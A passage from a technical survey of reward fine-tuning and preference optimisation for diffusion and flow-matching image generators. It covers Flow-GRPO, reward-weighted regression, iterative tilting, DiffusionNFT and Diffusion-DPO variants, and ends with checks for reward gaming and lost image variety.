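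Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the target distribution. It has the same effect as rescaling the reward, so a KL coefficient β acts like a temperature of β times the standard deviation, which is 0.37β in the first group and 0.14β in the second. The tilt is therefore stronger for prompts on which the model's scores vary little, and it changes during training.

Policy gradients need a noisy sampler, so Flow-GRPO adds noise of size σ_t = a√(t/(1 − t)) to the flow-matching sampler, along with the matching amount of score:

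x_{t−h} = x_t − h [v + (σ_t²/(2t)) (x_t + (1 − t)v)] + σ_t √h z

where v is the predicted velocity and z a fresh Gaussian draw. The memoryless schedule is the case a = √2. On a text-rendering task, Liu and colleagues found that training sped up as a rose to 0.7 and gained nothing more at 1.0. With much more noise, the images became so poor that the reward was zero and training failed.

At a = 0.7 the variance is about a quarter of the memoryless level. Under the formula for other noise schedules, even ideal training with a full path penalty would then change the learned score by only 39% of ∇V_t/α. Flow-GRPO also shares DPOK's incomplete KL gradient, so its optimum with the KL term is a compromise between reward and closeness to the base model, not the tilted distribution. Without the KL term, training only pushes the reward up. DanceGRPO, which appeared in the same month as Flow-GRPO, makes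 flow-matching samplers noisy in the same way, according to *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025), so the same concerns about the starting noise apply to it.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a detector-based reward on prompts from GenEval's own generator, and kept the test prompts separate. They used 10 sampling steps in training instead of the 40 used in testing, which made training more than four times faster. The share of correct images rose from 63% to 95% overall and from 50% to 95% on counting.

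This is the most encouraging result so far for the company that wants three apples. Backpropagation with a preference score got Flux to about 75% on counting at best. The base models differ, but Flow-GRPO probably did better mainly because its reward, unlike a preference score, counts objects.

The test used the same kind of detector as the reward, so part of the gain could come from exploiting the detector's mistakes. Other tests suggest that much of the gain is real. A model trained on prompts for two to four objects improved from 13% to 48% on prompts for five or six. On the numeracy part of T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.68. Flow-GRPO also reached 95% on GenEval without the KL term, but a measure of image quality on unrelated prompts dropped from 4.07 to 2.77. With the term, it fell only to 4.01.

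Training with noise and then generating without it loses some of the reward. In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a text-to-image model with DDPO on ImageReward, starting from a score of 0.32. With the standard DDPM noise level in training, the fine-tuned model scored 0.92 when sampled with noise and 0.84 without. Raising the noise parameter from 1.0 to 1.2 improved the scores to 1.03 with noise and 0.92 without, but both fell at 1.5.

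### Training on the generator's own images

Reward-weighted regression doesn't require computing the probabilities of sampling steps. The trainer draws images from the model, gives each a weight of exp(r/α), and runs ordinary denoising training with those weights. Filtering is a simpler version that trains only on the best images.

The weighted method has the right optimum if the aim is the tilted distribution, although Black and colleagues call it theoretically unjustified because the denoising loss is only a bound on the log probability. Weighting the base model's images by exp(r/α) gives the same averages as drawing images from the tilted distribution, so the best denoiser for the weighted data is the denoiser of the tilted distribution. This result does not depend on the sampler's starting noise. One round with unlimited images and a perfect fit would reach the tilted distribution. Further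 rounds on the new model's images tilt the distribution again and move it toward the reward maximum.

Filtering has a different optimum. If the trainer keeps the top 10% of outputs, the optimum for one round is the base distribution restricted to those outputs, which makes each of them ten times as likely as before.

In Black and colleagues' comparison, each round of either method used 10,000 images and 400 updates. The two methods performed similarly, and both did worse than DDPO. Collecting smaller batches more often helped up to a point, but not enough to match DDPO.

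The weakness of exponential weights is that a few images can dominate the training. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted images that would be about as informative:

n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

If the base distribution is standard normal and the reward is the sampled number, n_eff is about n exp(−1/α²) when n is large. The table compares one large tilt with 16 equal, smaller tilts that together reach the same target.

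| α | Effective share, one tilt | Out of 10,000 samples | Effective share in each of 16 tilts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 3,700 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 180 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 0.00001% | less than one | 94% |

In the last row, the tilted distribution has a mean of 4, but the largest of 10,000 base samples is typically about 3.85, so reweighting those samples usually can't produce the right mean. With 16 tilts, the mean moves by only 0.25 per round, and each round samples from the model updated in the previous one.

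### Many small tilts

Iterative Tilting, by Pachebat and colleagues, applies this idea to the score. With very small steps, it would ideally produce the tilted distribution. The test used two Gaussian bumps, which the exact tilt moves upward without changing their shape, so an accurate fine-tuned model should have about the same negative log-likelihood as the base model, 3.28. The fine-tuned models had values of 6.48, 6.94, 7.23 and 6.34 after 20, 50, 100 and 200 tilts. Using more, smaller tilts didn't reliably improve the result, even in two dimensions, and fitting errors seem to have outweighed the gain in accuracy per step.

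Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025), in *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning*, independently developed a continuous version of Iterative Tilting for flow-matching models. Their method can account for the full effect of each tilt, while Iterative Tilting keeps only the first-order term. They report competitive results on Stable Diffusion.

The strongest evidence for small tilts comes from text generation. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes masked diffusion language models, which start from a fully hidden text and reveal it a few tokens at a time. The probability of a finished output is also intractable here, because the same text can be revealed in many different orders.

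The method raises 1/α from zero in steps of size h. In each stage, a frozen copy of the model generates texts, the trainer masks some tokens, and the network learns to predict them, with each text's loss weighted by exp(hr), where r is its reward. For any step size, the exact minimiser of this loss is the model for the next tilted distribution, so exact minimisation at every stage ends at the target tilted distribution.

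A correction reduces the noise in this training. For each hidden token, the target combines the frozen model's own prediction, with weight 1, and the actual token, with weight exp(hr) − 1. When a text has zero reward, the actual token gets no weight, so the target is the frozen model's prediction. In a maze-solving test, removing the correction or tripling h made the model collapse onto a few nearly identical paths.

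The main experiment fine-tuned LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, separately for each task:

| Task | Before | Chen and colleagues | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 27.7% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 16.8% | 81.3% | 70.7% |
| MATH500 | 32.4% | 36.0% | 40.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.2% | 81.6% | 86.1% |

On Countdown, h = 6 worked best among the values tried (1.5, 3, 6 and 12) with the same total computation. The paper attributes the weaker results at small h to errors that build up over many incomplete stages. It is unclear how far this applies to images, where the data are continuous and a reward is rarely as clear-cut as a solved Sudoku.

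### Rejection at an intermediate noise level

Anil and colleagues avoid extreme weights by keeping a fixed share of the images. Their basic method, GRAFT, draws M images per prompt from the base model, keeps the K with the highest reward, and trains on them in the ordinary way. The optimum is a tilt that depends on how the images rank by reward. This tilt can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of M/K, so it is weaker than a strong exponential tilt, but the method always has K images per prompt to train on.

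P-GRAFT, an extension of GRAFT, trains only the early, noisy part of the denoising chain. It ranks the finished images but trains on the noisy samples x_t that led to them. During generation, the fine-tuned model denoises down to level t and the base model finishes the image.

Choosing t involves a trade-off. At high noise, the score is closer to that of a plain Gaussian and easier to learn, but x_t is less informative about the final reward. For a small-molecule generator with a reward of 1 for stable molecules, knowing x_t halfway through sampling reduced the variance of the reward by only 2%, compared with 37% when a quarter of the steps were left.

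P-GRAFT's optimum is tilted less strongly towards high reward than GRAFT's. It favours noisy samples that tend to lead to good images, but the base model then completes each one with its usual mix of good and bad outcomes. P-GRAFT still did better in practice. On Stable Diffusion 2, Anil and colleagues kept the best 10 of 100 images per prompt. VQAScore rose from 66.9 to 70.5 with GRAFT and to 71.9 with P-GRAFT, which switched to the base model for the last quarter of the steps. For molecules, the proportion that were stable rose from 90.5% to 90.8% with GRAFT and to 92.6% with P-GRAFT, even though GRAFT used nine times as many sampling rounds.

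Training only the late steps worked much worse than training the early ones. This fits the earlier finding that the first steps largely determine an image's content.

### DiffusionNFT

Filtering throws away the bad images, although they also carry information. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, use both. One iteration works as follows:

1. Draw a group of images for each prompt with any sampler, including one without fresh noise.
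2. Subtract the group's average reward, divide by a normalising constant, clip to the range −1 to 1, and rescale to a number r between 0 and 1.
3. Add noise to each image, as in ordinary training, and compute the true velocity v = ε − x_0.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce

   r ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖v⁻ − v‖²

   where v⁺ = v_old + β(v_θ − v_old) and v⁻ = v_old − β(v_θ − v_old).

v_old is the prediction of the model that generated the images. Since v⁻ is the reflection of v⁺ through v_old, a good image pulls the new prediction toward its velocity and a bad one pushes it away. An image with r = 0.5 has no net effect.

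Expanding the squares gives the minimiser:

v_θ(x_t) = v_old(x_t) + (2/β) Cov(r, v | x_t)

This is the same first-order update for a small tilt as in Iterative Tilting, with α = β/2. Zheng and colleagues use β = 1 or 0.1, so α is 0.5 or 0.05 for a reward between 0 and 1. Those tilts are too strong for a first-order formula to be accurate, so a single round doesn't generally target an exact tilted distribution. No term in the published algorithm pulls v_old back to the base model, so the tilts accumulate over the rounds and training moves toward the reward maximum.

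The main experiment again used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Before fine-tuning, the model scores 24% on GenEval without guidance and 63% with it. DiffusionNFT reached 98% without guidance within about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO, using guidance, needed more than 5,000 to reach 95%. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in elapsed time.

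In another run, Zheng and colleagues trained one model on five rewards. It reached 94% on GenEval. Its score on ImageReward, which was not one of the five, was 1.49, compared with 0.85 for the base model with guidance.

Without the v⁻ term, which uses the bad images, the reward collapsed almost immediately. GRAFT trains only on good images and did not collapse, probably because it draws them all from the unchanged base model, whereas DiffusionNFT keeps training on its own latest outputs. The speed at which v_old follows the new model matters for the same reason. Copying the new weights into v_old after every iteration gave fast early progress and then instability, so Zheng and colleagues update v_old quickly at first and more slowly later. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts the method to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer stretch of the path.

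## Direct preference optimisation for diffusion models

The fine-tuning methods above all need a reward for each image, but many developers only have records of which image people preferred in a pair. They could train a reward model on those choices and then fine-tune the generator against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on the preference pairs. DPO was introduced for language models in 2023, and Wallace, Dang and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models later that year as Diffusion-DPO.

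### Deriving the loss from the tilt

The derivation starts from the formula for the tilted distribution, solved for the reward:

r(x) = α log [p*(x) / p_base(x)] + α log Z

The constant Z is intractable, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both images in a pair have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, so it cancels. Writing x^w for the preferred image (the winner) and x^l for the rejected one,

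r(x^w) − r(x^l) = α log [p*(x^w) / p_base(x^w)] − α log [p*(x^l) / p_base(x^l)]

DPO puts the trainable model p_θ in place of p* and minimises the negative log probability of the annotators' choices:

L(θ) = −E log σ( α log [p_θ(x^w) / p_base(x^w)] − α log [p_θ(x^l) / p_base(x^l)] )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The quantity α log [p_θ(x)/p_base(x)] is called the implicit reward, because the generator's own probabilities now do the work of a reward model.

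In the example with three outputs A, B and C and rewards 0, 1 and 2, annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry formula choose B over A and C over B 73% of the time, and C over A 88% of the time. In the distribution tilted at α = 1, the log ratio is exactly 1 higher for C than for B, and σ(1) is 73%. With enough of these choices, DPO therefore reaches the tilted probabilities of 40%, 39% and 21% without computing a reward or Z. At α = 0.25, the same choices lead to the stronger tilt because the log ratios must then differ by 4.

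### From probabilities to denoising errors

A diffusion model cannot easily supply log p_θ(x) for a finished image. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, set out how Diffusion-DPO gets around this:

1. Replace the probability of each image with the probability of a whole denoising path, averaged over the paths by which the model could have reached that image.
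2. Move the average over paths and steps outside the function −log σ. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the new loss is at least as large as the old one. Training minimises this upper bound and needs only one random step at a time.
3. Sampling the paths that lead to a given image is intractable, so add noise to the image instead, as in ordinary training.

The log ratio for a single step is then a difference between squared errors. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write out the full loss, which in the notation used here is

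L(θ) = −E log σ(u), with u = −β T ω_t Δ

Δ = [‖ε^w − ε_θ(x_t^w, t)‖² − ‖ε^w − ε_base(x_t^w, t)‖²] − [‖ε^l − ε_θ(x_t^l, t)‖² − ‖ε^l − ε_base(x_t^l, t)‖²]

Here x_t^w = a_t x_0^w + b_t ε^w is the preferred image with noise added, x_t^l is the same for the rejected image, and ω_t is a weight for each noise level. The average is over pairs, times and noise draws. The margin u combines two brackets. The first is negative if the trained network denoises the preferred image better than the base network does, and the second is positive if the trained network denoises the rejected image worse than the base network does.

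Each update takes four network calls, two with gradients, and no sampling. Stability AI applied the method to Stable Diffusion 3 by training rank-128 LoRA matrices for 2,000 to 4,000 iterations. D3PO, another early adaptation, treats each denoising step as a decision, as DDPO does, and applies the DPO loss to the steps' log probabilities.

In practice, developers hold ω_t constant and include both it and T in β. Typical values of β are therefore between 2,000 and 6,000 and don't directly give the temperature α.

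### One pair in numbers

Suppose the factor βTω_t is 2,000 and each squared error is averaged over all the numbers in the latent. At some noise level, the base network has an error of 0.1000 on the preferred image and 0.1200 on the rejected one.

| Trained network | Error on preferred | Error on rejected | Δ | u | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1000 | 0.1200 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
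| Better on preferred, worse on rejected | 0.0995 | 0.1203 | −0.0008 | 1.6 | 0.184 |
| Worse on both | 0.1004 | 0.1216 | −0.0012 | 2.4 | 0.087 |

The last row has the lowest loss, even though the network denoises the preferred image worse than before training. This is possible because the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in error on the two images. The error on the preferred image can fall only so far, since no network can recover the noise exactly from a noisy image, whereas the error on the rejected image can rise indefinitely. Two images for the same prompt usually have a lot in common, so a network that gets worse at denoising one is likely to get worse at denoising the other.

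Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, saw an extreme form of this. They replaced the base network in the loss with a copy of the current model every 32 updates. The margin kept growing, but so did the prediction errors, and eventually image quality collapsed. With the base network fixed, as in ordinary Diffusion-DPO, the model stayed fairly close to its starting point. A falling loss is therefore not enough to judge a run. Logging the error on preferred images separately takes almost no extra computation, since it is already computed for the loss.

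### What the loss approximates

When noised images replace real sampling paths, the average log probability of a path becomes the variational bound on log p(x_0) used in ordinary diffusion training. Diffusion-DPO therefore compares two lower bounds, one for each network, and their difference is not a bound on the difference in log p(x_0). The comparison is accurate if both networks reverse the noising process exactly, as the ideal network for the tilted distribution would. Even then, the constant ω_t makes it inaccurate, because the errors no longer add up to the bound. The starting noise causes little trouble here, since the derivation uses DDPM steps, which are nearly memoryless.

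Moving the average outside −log σ also shifts the optimum. Suppose there are only two noise levels and annotators prefer one image to the other 73% of the time, which means a reward gap of 1. In the tilted model, the margins at the two levels might be 2 and 0. They average 1, so the loss with the average inside −log σ is at its minimum of 0.58. Diffusion-DPO puts each margin through its own sigmoid, which gives an average loss of 0.68. Training can reduce this to 0.58 by making both margins 1, which takes the model away from the tilted distribution.

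### Pick-a-Pic and pairs from other models

Most of this research uses training data from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset collected through a web application. Users typed a prompt, saw two generated images and chose one or declared a tie. Version 2 has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, excluding ties, which make up about 12% of the data. The images come from SDXL-beta, an early version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

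The preference data are noisy. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, scored the pairs with PickScore and found that the two images in most pairs score nearly the same. Such pairs often differ only in style, so another annotator might well have chosen the other image. Some prompts are also sexual or violent.

Yang and colleagues ranked the preference pairs by the PickScore gap, prompt quality as judged by a language model, and how much the prompt differed from others. They trained SDXL on less than 0.5% of the pairs. Human raters preferred the resulting model 17% more often than the model trained on all the data, and for harmless prompts the rate of harmful images fell by more than half. However, the ranking reintroduces a reward model, PickScore, which was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic.

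Pairs from other generators raise a further problem. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, trace it to an assumption in DPO that the pairs come from the optimal model, but the derivation works for pairs from any source, as long as they connect all the outputs the base model can produce.

But it does need that coverage, because if annotators in the three-output example compare only A and B, the loss fixes the ratio of A to B and does not constrain C. A model that produces C 90% of the time, A 5.1% and B 4.9% has the same loss as the tilted distribution. Similarly, when an image generator is trained on other models' pictures, the effect on its own typical pictures depends on how the network generalises.

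The quality of the images in the pairs also matters. Li and colleagues measured average scores on Pick-a-Pic test prompts for several fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Imitation here means ordinary denoising training on only the preferred images.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.66 | 0.261 | −0.15 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.06 | 0.264 | 0.08 |
| Imitation | 21.24 | 0.270 | 0.50 |

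On Stable Diffusion 1.5, simple imitation beats Diffusion-DPO on every score, probably because most images in the dataset are better than the model's own. But in the tests in *DSPO* (Zhu, Xiao and Honavar, 2025), imitation made SDXL worse. The imitation-trained model's images beat the base model's on PickScore for only 21% of prompts, compared with 75% for Diffusion-DPO. Comparisons between two images can evidently improve a model even when its own images are better than both.

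This makes Stable Diffusion 1.5 a poor test of new DPO variants, because a variant that includes some imitation will tend to beat Diffusion-DPO on it, whatever else the variant changes.

### When DPO and reward fine-tuning have the same target

DPO targets the same tilted distribution as KL-penalised reward fine-tuning at the same α if four conditions hold:

- Annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward in question.
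- The pairs cover the base model's outputs.
- There are enough choices to estimate how often each image wins.
- The loss uses exact log probabilities of finished images.

The model must also be flexible enough to represent the target distribution. Diffusion-DPO doesn't meet the last condition on the list, and training on Pick-a-Pic usually doesn't meet the two before it. Diffusion-DPO therefore produces a distribution that is related to the target but has an unknown effective α.

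The number of choices recorded per pair affects how far the model moves. If C beats B every time, the fitted reward gap is infinite at any α, and the loss keeps falling as the model shifts further in favour of C over B. With only one choice recorded per pair, early stopping and disagreement between similar pairs limit this shift.

A developer who has a reward model can use it to label pairs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InPO*, relabelled Pick-a-Pic with PickScore and HPS and got further gains on those two scores. But always labelling the higher-scoring image the winner discards the size of the reward gap. Drawing the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability keeps that information and restores the intended target distribution.

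The company that wants three apples could make its own pairs by generating images, counting the apples and pairing each correct image with an incorrect one. This solves the coverage problem. But because the correct image always wins, α has no effect on the optimum. Nothing in the pairs preserves the mix of photographs and watercolours among the correct images either, whereas the exponential tilt would preserve it.

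### Forward and reverse KL

Another difference appears when the model q cannot represent the target p* exactly. KL-penalised reward fine-tuning minimises the reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p*), which averages over the model's outputs, whereas the forward KL, KL(p* ‖ q), averages over the target's.

Forward and reverse KL give the same best model only if the model can match the target. Suppose the target has two equal bumps at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model is a single bell curve. The forward KL is smallest for a curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 2.06, which covers both bumps and the empty space between them. The reverse KL is smallest for a curve that fits only one bump.

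Li and colleagues prove that DPO is related to the forward KL. They consider many paths per prompt instead of two, all drawn from the base model and weighted by their rewards. As the number of paths grows, the gradient of the DPO loss becomes the gradient of

KL( p̂* ‖ p̂_θ ), where p̂* ∝ p_base exp(r) and p̂_θ ∝ p_θ^β p_base^(1−β)

The two distributions are equal when p_θ is the tilt at α = β. Diffusion-DPO's step-by-step loss is an upper bound on this objective. Li and colleagues argue that the forward KL spreads the model over too many kinds of image and makes its outputs blurry or diluted. But a large image generator is far more flexible than a bell curve, so it is unclear how much the direction of the KL matters for such a model.

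Their own method, DMPO, uses the reverse KL. For a pair, the loss is

f(u) = σ(u) log [σ(u) / (1 − κ)] + σ(−u) log [σ(−u) / κ]

with the same margin u as before and a small constant κ, set to 0.01. They also prove that it has the same gradient direction as KL-penalised reward maximisation, but only for β = 1 and many samples from the base model. The experiments used pairs from other models and β = 2,000 or 6,000, although those values also absorb T and ω_t.

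On the Pick-a-Pic prompts in the table above, DMPO reached 21.65 on PickScore, 0.271 on HPSv2 and 0.54 on ImageReward. In a study with 100 prompts and 1,500 judgements, human raters preferred its images to those of every other method tested. The paper's headline figure of 64.6% is DMPO's lowest PickScore win rate against any competing method, where the win rate is the share of prompts on which DMPO scored higher. Against imitation, its win rates were between 47.5% and 51.3% on HPSv2 and between 50.2% and 56% on ImageReward, so its advantage depends heavily on the measure.

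The improvement may have little to do with the order of the KL. DMPO's loss is smallest at u = log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, and rises beyond that, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling. DMPO also gives less weight to pairs that the model gets badly wrong. At u = −4, the slope of DPO's loss has magnitude 0.98, about twice its value at u = 0, while DMPO's has magnitude 0.15, about an eighth of its value at u = 0. This is probably an advantage when labels are as noisy as Pick-a-Pic's. Training DPO with smoothed labels, which treat each choice as 99% certain, would also put its optimum at 4.6 and so could test whether the finite optimum explains the improvement.

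DMPO's derivation also has a gap, because moving the average outside the loss gives an upper bound only where f is convex, which at κ = 0.01 means for u above about −0.4. For single pairs, u can easily fall below this value, although Li and colleagues argue that training moves u upward from zero.

### Protecting the preferred image

Several variants make it harder to reduce the loss by damaging both images. DSPO, by Zhu and colleagues, returns to ordinary denoising training on the preferred image but changes the target. Instead of the true noise ε^w, the network has to predict

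ε^w + β (1 − σ(r_w − r_l)) (ε_θ − ε_base)

where r_w and r_l are implicit rewards at the noise level in question, and both predictions are for the noisy preferred image. The extra term pushes the network further in the direction it has already moved from the base model, and shrinks once the preferred image is well ahead. (Zhu and colleagues motivate the method by the gap between Diffusion-DPO's loss and the original DPO loss, but state the inequality the wrong way round.)

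On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DSPO beats the base model on PickScore for 73.6% of Pick-a-Pic test prompts, compared with 71.6% for Diffusion-DPO and 70.2% for imitation. For SDXL, Zhu and colleagues used the base model's score in place of the part of the target that imitates the data, because the images in the data are worse than those SDXL generates. DSPO did better than Diffusion-DPO on HPSv2 (80.0% against 76.2%) and slightly worse on PickScore (74.0% against 75.2%).

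MaPO, by Hong and colleagues, drops the base network from the loss altogether. It adds two terms: the ordinary denoising loss on the preferred image, and (1/β) times

−log σ( φ(ℓ_w) − φ(ℓ_l) ), where φ(ℓ) = (ℓ / (e^ℓ − 1))^β

Here ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the denoising losses on the preferred and rejected images. The function φ stays between 0 and 1, so the logarithmic expression cannot fall below 0.31, and raising the loss on the rejected image brings only a limited gain. Training SDXL this way took 14.5% less time than with Diffusion-DPO.

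MaPO uses no base network and so has no KL term, which means it doesn't target a tilt of the base model. This is a disadvantage when the aim is to preserve the base model's style, but useful for teaching the model something new. In Hong and colleagues' tests, MaPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO was small when the preferred images resembled the base model's and largest when they were cartoons. Training only to imitate the preferred images did worse in these tests, so the comparison with rejected images matters too.

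On general preferences, Hong and colleagues found that MaPO and Diffusion-DPO had the same PickScore, 22.9, but MaPO had a higher aesthetic score, 6.34 against 6.03. In Zhu and colleagues' test, MaPO again did better on aesthetics, but it beat the base SDXL on PickScore for only 54% of prompts, compared with 75% for Diffusion-DPO.

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive a DPO loss from a separate objective for each denoising step. It has an additional term inside the sigmoid, which measures how far the trained network has moved from the base network on each image. With d = ε_θ − ε_base for the change in prediction and e = ε − ε_base for the base network's error, the squares cancel and the margin simplifies to

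u = 2βTω_t (e_w · d_w − e_l · d_l)

In Diffusion-DPO, a large random change to the prediction for the rejected image increases the margin because it raises the squared error. In the step-level loss, such a change has no effect on average, because only movement toward or away from the true noise affects the margin. This removes one easy way to increase the margin by worsening the prediction for the rejected image, but the margin can still grow without limit.

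The step-level objective uses the expected reward under the base model instead of the value function, so even ideal training on it doesn't generally produce the tilted distribution.

### Moving the reference and choosing the noise

Kang and colleagues think ordinary Diffusion-DPO stays too close to the base model. They repeatedly replace the reference network in the loss with the current model, but stop doing so once the current model has drifted a set distance from the original. They estimate this distance from the difference between the two models' denoising losses on some of the preferred images.

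They also train more often at high noise, where the implicit reward predicts the annotators' choices less accurately. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DPO had a PickScore of 21.36. The moving reference raised it to 21.88, and both changes together raised it to 21.93. Training more often at high noise without the moving reference lowered it to 21.10. Lowering β from 5,000 to 1,000, the obvious way to let the model move further from the reference, didn't help.

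The tilts accumulate with each new reference, as they do in DiffusionNFT. In an earlier version of the paper, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) added the same changes to DSPO. DSPO's average win rate against the base model rose only from 76.9% to 77.5%, while Diffusion-DPO's rose from 69.4% to 78.8%. Perhaps DSPO improved less because it already moves further from the base model.

InPO instead changes how the noisy images are made. Adding random noise to a picture from the dataset gives a noisy image that the model might never pass through when generating that picture. Lu and colleagues run the noiseless sampler backwards from the picture, in ten steps, to find noisy images that the model would turn into something close to it.

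InPO's backward run adds computation to each update, but training needed only 400 updates. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training took 57.6 GPU hours, compared with 204.8 for Diffusion-DPO, and the median PickScore was 21.89, compared with 21.27. Part of this gain comes from an earlier stage in which Lu and colleagues trained the model to imitate the preferred images. Without that stage, the score was still 21.76. On SDXL, where they skipped it, InPO beat Diffusion-DPO for 66% of prompts from one test set on HPS, but only 47% on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text.

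### Where in the image the preference lies

A preference label applies to the whole image, although the reason for it may be a small detail. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for a robot with the number 42 on its chest. One image may win because the number is legible, but Diffusion-DPO trains equally on the background, the pose and the lighting.

ToPO, published in September 2026, estimates which differences matter from the pair itself:

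1. Add the same noise to both images and let the frozen base network denoise them, at four noise levels.
2. Compare the errors at each location. Locations and noise levels with larger differences get more weight.
3. Use the network's attention maps for the preferred image to find which words each location depicts, and raise the weight of locations tied to words on which the images differ.
4. Train with the Diffusion-DPO loss, using these weights.

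The label still determines the direction of the update. In a controlled test, words for the colour, shape or texture that differed between the images received 26% to 40% more weight than comparable words. After 500 updates on SDXL, human raters preferred ToPO to Diffusion-DPO in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons. ToPO also adds a small loss on the average of the two images, so the word weighting may not account for the whole improvement.

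With these weights, the margin no longer estimates a ratio of image probabilities, which further weakens the link to the tilted distribution. The trade-off may still suit the company with the apples, because in a pair that differs in both the number of apples and the background, ToPO would at least tend to emphasise the apples.

### Using pairs for safety

DPO suits safety training because a safe and an unsafe image for the same prompt form a preference pair. SafetyDPO uses such pairs to suppress the same harmful content for all users. Lei and colleagues tailor the suppressed content to each user, arguing that a medical teacher and a parent need different limits.

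The dataset has 44,100 pairs and 1,000 simulated users. For each sensitive concept, a language model writes an unsafe prompt and a safe version of it. For the unsafe prompt, the safe image is preferred if the user's profile bans the category, and the unsafe image is preferred if the profile allows it. For the safe prompt, the safe image is always preferred. A small added network feeds the user's profile into the frozen generator, and the Diffusion-DPO loss trains only this network.

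Lei and colleagues report that strict profiles suppressed harmful content better than methods with one fixed standard, while permissive profiles gave better-looking images. But a language model inferred the users' limits from attributes such as age, religion and health, so real people with those attributes may want different limits.

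## Checking a fine-tuned generator for reward gaming and lost variety

All the training methods described so far can raise a generator's score without improving its images. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward gaming as a rise in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse. *GARDO* (2025) gives a formal definition, in which a model that maximises the measured reward has a lower true reward than the base model. The three-output example with the overrated output C meets this definition, because a model that always produces C has a true reward of 0, compared with 0.25 for the base model.

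A generator can also lose variety, producing images that each look fine but are all nearly the same. A reward network that scores one image at a time can't detect this. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls this problem diversity collapse. It needs a different test from what the paper calls semantic collapse, where the images no longer show what the prompt asked for.

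### Unseen prompts and held-out rewards

The easiest check is to measure the training reward on new prompts. Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT-LV on HPSv2 with prompts from Pick-a-Pic and tested it on the HPSv2 benchmark. It averaged 0.335, compared with 0.270 for the base model and 0.354 for a model trained on the benchmark's own training prompts. Training on Pick-a-Pic prompts therefore produced over three quarters of the gain from training on the benchmark's own, so most of that gain didn't depend on memorising prompts. The check can still miss reward gaming, because an image feature that the reward network overrates will usually raise scores on new prompts too.

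Some test prompts should ask for the opposite of what the reward favours, because failures on such prompts would not show up in an average over ordinary ones. For example, Clark and colleagues' largest model, trained on a mix of three rewards, sometimes produced detailed images when the prompt called for a simple drawing.

The next check is to score the generator's images with a held-out reward, one not used in training. When Clark and colleagues used DRaFT-LV to train on PickScore, the HPSv2 score reached 0.287, a gain only about 21% as large as the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. Some of the shortfall comes from the two reward networks having learned from different people's choices, rather than from gaming. A held-out score that falls while the training reward keeps rising is a clearer warning.

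The held-out reward should also be independent of the training reward. HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned from OpenCLIP-H, so they may make the same mistakes. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* doesn't count any measure that uses the same image encoder as the training reward or a closely related one. A company that trained with one object detector could check the apples with another, and count them by hand in a few hundred images.

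### Measuring variety

DreamSim is a network trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look. To measure variety with it:

1. Generate n images for one prompt from different starting noises.
2. Compute DreamSim's feature vector for each image and scale it to length 1, giving z_1, …, z_n.
3. Average 1 − z_i · z_j over all pairs of different images.
4. Repeat for many prompts and average the results.

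Step 3 doesn't require going through the pairs, because the average equals

[n/(n − 1)] (1 − ‖z̄‖²)

where z̄ is the mean feature vector. Leaving out the first factor makes the result 25% too low with four images, but only 1.6% too low with 64.

The same calculation works with CLIP features. Suppose that all photographs of the apples share one feature vector, all watercolours share another, and the two vectors are at right angles. With many images, an even mix scores 0.5, a mix with 90% photographs scores 0.18, and photographs alone score 0. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct images. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of K/n, where K is the similarity matrix and n is the number of images. For the same three cases, it is 2, 1.4 and 1. The Vendi score depends on n, so both models must be scored on the same number of images.

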